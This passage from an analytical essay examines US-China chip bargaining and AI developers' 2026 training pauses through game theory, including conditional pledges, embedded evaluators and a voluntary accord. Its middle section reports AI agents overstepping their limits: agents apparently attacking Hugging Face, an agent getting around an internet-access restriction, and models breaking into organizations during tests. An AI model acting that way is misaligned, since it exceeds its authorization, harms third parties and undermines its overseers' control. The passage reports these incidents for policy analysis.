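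These events make it hard to treat the United States as a single party with one ranking of the outcomes. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the rule was written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own rule. Zhou said China recognized the "different practices" of different American agencies. If China believed that Trump himself opposed the restrictions, it had a reason to wait for him to soften them instead of punishing the whole government.

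Chips and minerals were also only part of the bargaining. The two governments discussed tariffs, farm exports, drug controls and Iran, and they had agreed on a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of trade. Shortly after China extended the gallium suspension, a Chinese airline ordered 50 Boeing jets, which helped fulfill a promise from a summit in May. The Straits Times found no evidence that these moves were connected to Huang's return. But if a government can trade an aircraft order for a chip license, a table that leaves out aircraft can make an exchange look like a concession made for nothing in return.

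The parties' relative strength can change even if they return to the same positions. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that analysts think Trump gained little from three summits in 2026, while Xi improved his standing in the world. If they are right, China could demand more at the next renewal even if every control stayed the same.

### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

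AI developers also paused and resumed some of their work in 2026, but mostly for reasons that had little to do with bargaining. In July, OpenAI found that a group of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had probably attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

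On 20 September, an agent in another training run got around a restriction on internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI later shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

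OpenAI stopped training its best models at full speed, resumed, and stopped again. A record of only these changes would look much like a cycle, though none of them required a move by a competitor. Suppose a developer gains 5 a month from continuing to train and would lose 40 from another serious incident. If the chance of an incident is 20 percent a month, the expected loss is 8, so the developer pauses. If new safeguards cut the chance to 5 percent, the expected loss falls to 2 and it resumes. Another failure raises its estimate of the danger, and it pauses again.

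Anthropic, a rival developer, also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured tests. Both companies had incidents in the same summer, and each had enough reason to stop even if the other had carried on, so we can't treat Anthropic's pause as a response to OpenAI's.

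These pauses show that a developer will sometimes give up time in a race even when no agreement requires it. They are weak evidence that a developer would give up time to keep an agreement, because a company that stops when its own systems are out of control is also protecting itself. A joint pause may require a company to stop when its own systems seem safe.

### Pledges that depend on competitors

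Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It changed this policy in February 2026. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would now pause only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors.

This condition differs from "we will hold back if you do". Two developers can't both have a significant lead over each other, so if both adopted Anthropic's condition, at most one would be bound to pause at any time. The follower would be free to continue, and so would the leader once the follower had closed enough of the gap. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the leader similarly pauses when it is far ahead of a racing follower. Such a pledge can slow the leader for a while, but it can't produce a joint pause.

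The condition is also hard to check. Anthropic would have to judge its own lead, and its competitors don't publish everything they have built. A company that wanted to continue could truthfully say it wasn't sure it was ahead.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he agreed about pacing and promised to match that commitment.

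OpenAI's promise is the clearest case of one developer answering another's offer, but the two companies matched each other only on monitoring. Neither promised to slow down if the other did. Accepting an evaluator is probably much easier than stopping a training run, so their willingness to accept one is little evidence that they would stop.

Such promises resemble a stag hunt if a developer that was certain of the other's restraint would hold back too, and a prisoner's dilemma if it would be tempted to race. We can't tell which game it is from the wording, because a promise to hold back if the other does makes sense in both. In a prisoner's dilemma, it can be the start of a strategy like tit for tat.

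Anthropic's decision to drop its old pledge also doesn't show whether the companies are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Holding back alone is a party's worst outcome in both games, so a developer that expected its rivals to race would abandon an unconditional pledge in either one. The companies may also face different games. A developer that fears an accident more than losing the race could be in a stag hunt, while its rival is in a prisoner's dilemma. The first would then hold back if it trusted the second, but this would be a mistake because the rival would still prefer to race.

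Embedded evaluators would help in both games. In a stag hunt, they could assure each company that the other was holding back, and neither would then want to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, they could reveal a breach sooner, but the companies would still need a way to punish it. In both games, the evaluators would have to be able to tell the other company or the public what they found. Evaluators who reported only to their host company could make its models safer without giving its rival any assurance.

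On 29 September 2026, Trump signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. The accord could still be self-enforcing if customers or investors punished companies for leaving. But if a company's auditor demanded a long delay to a major model, the company might lose more by waiting than by leaving.
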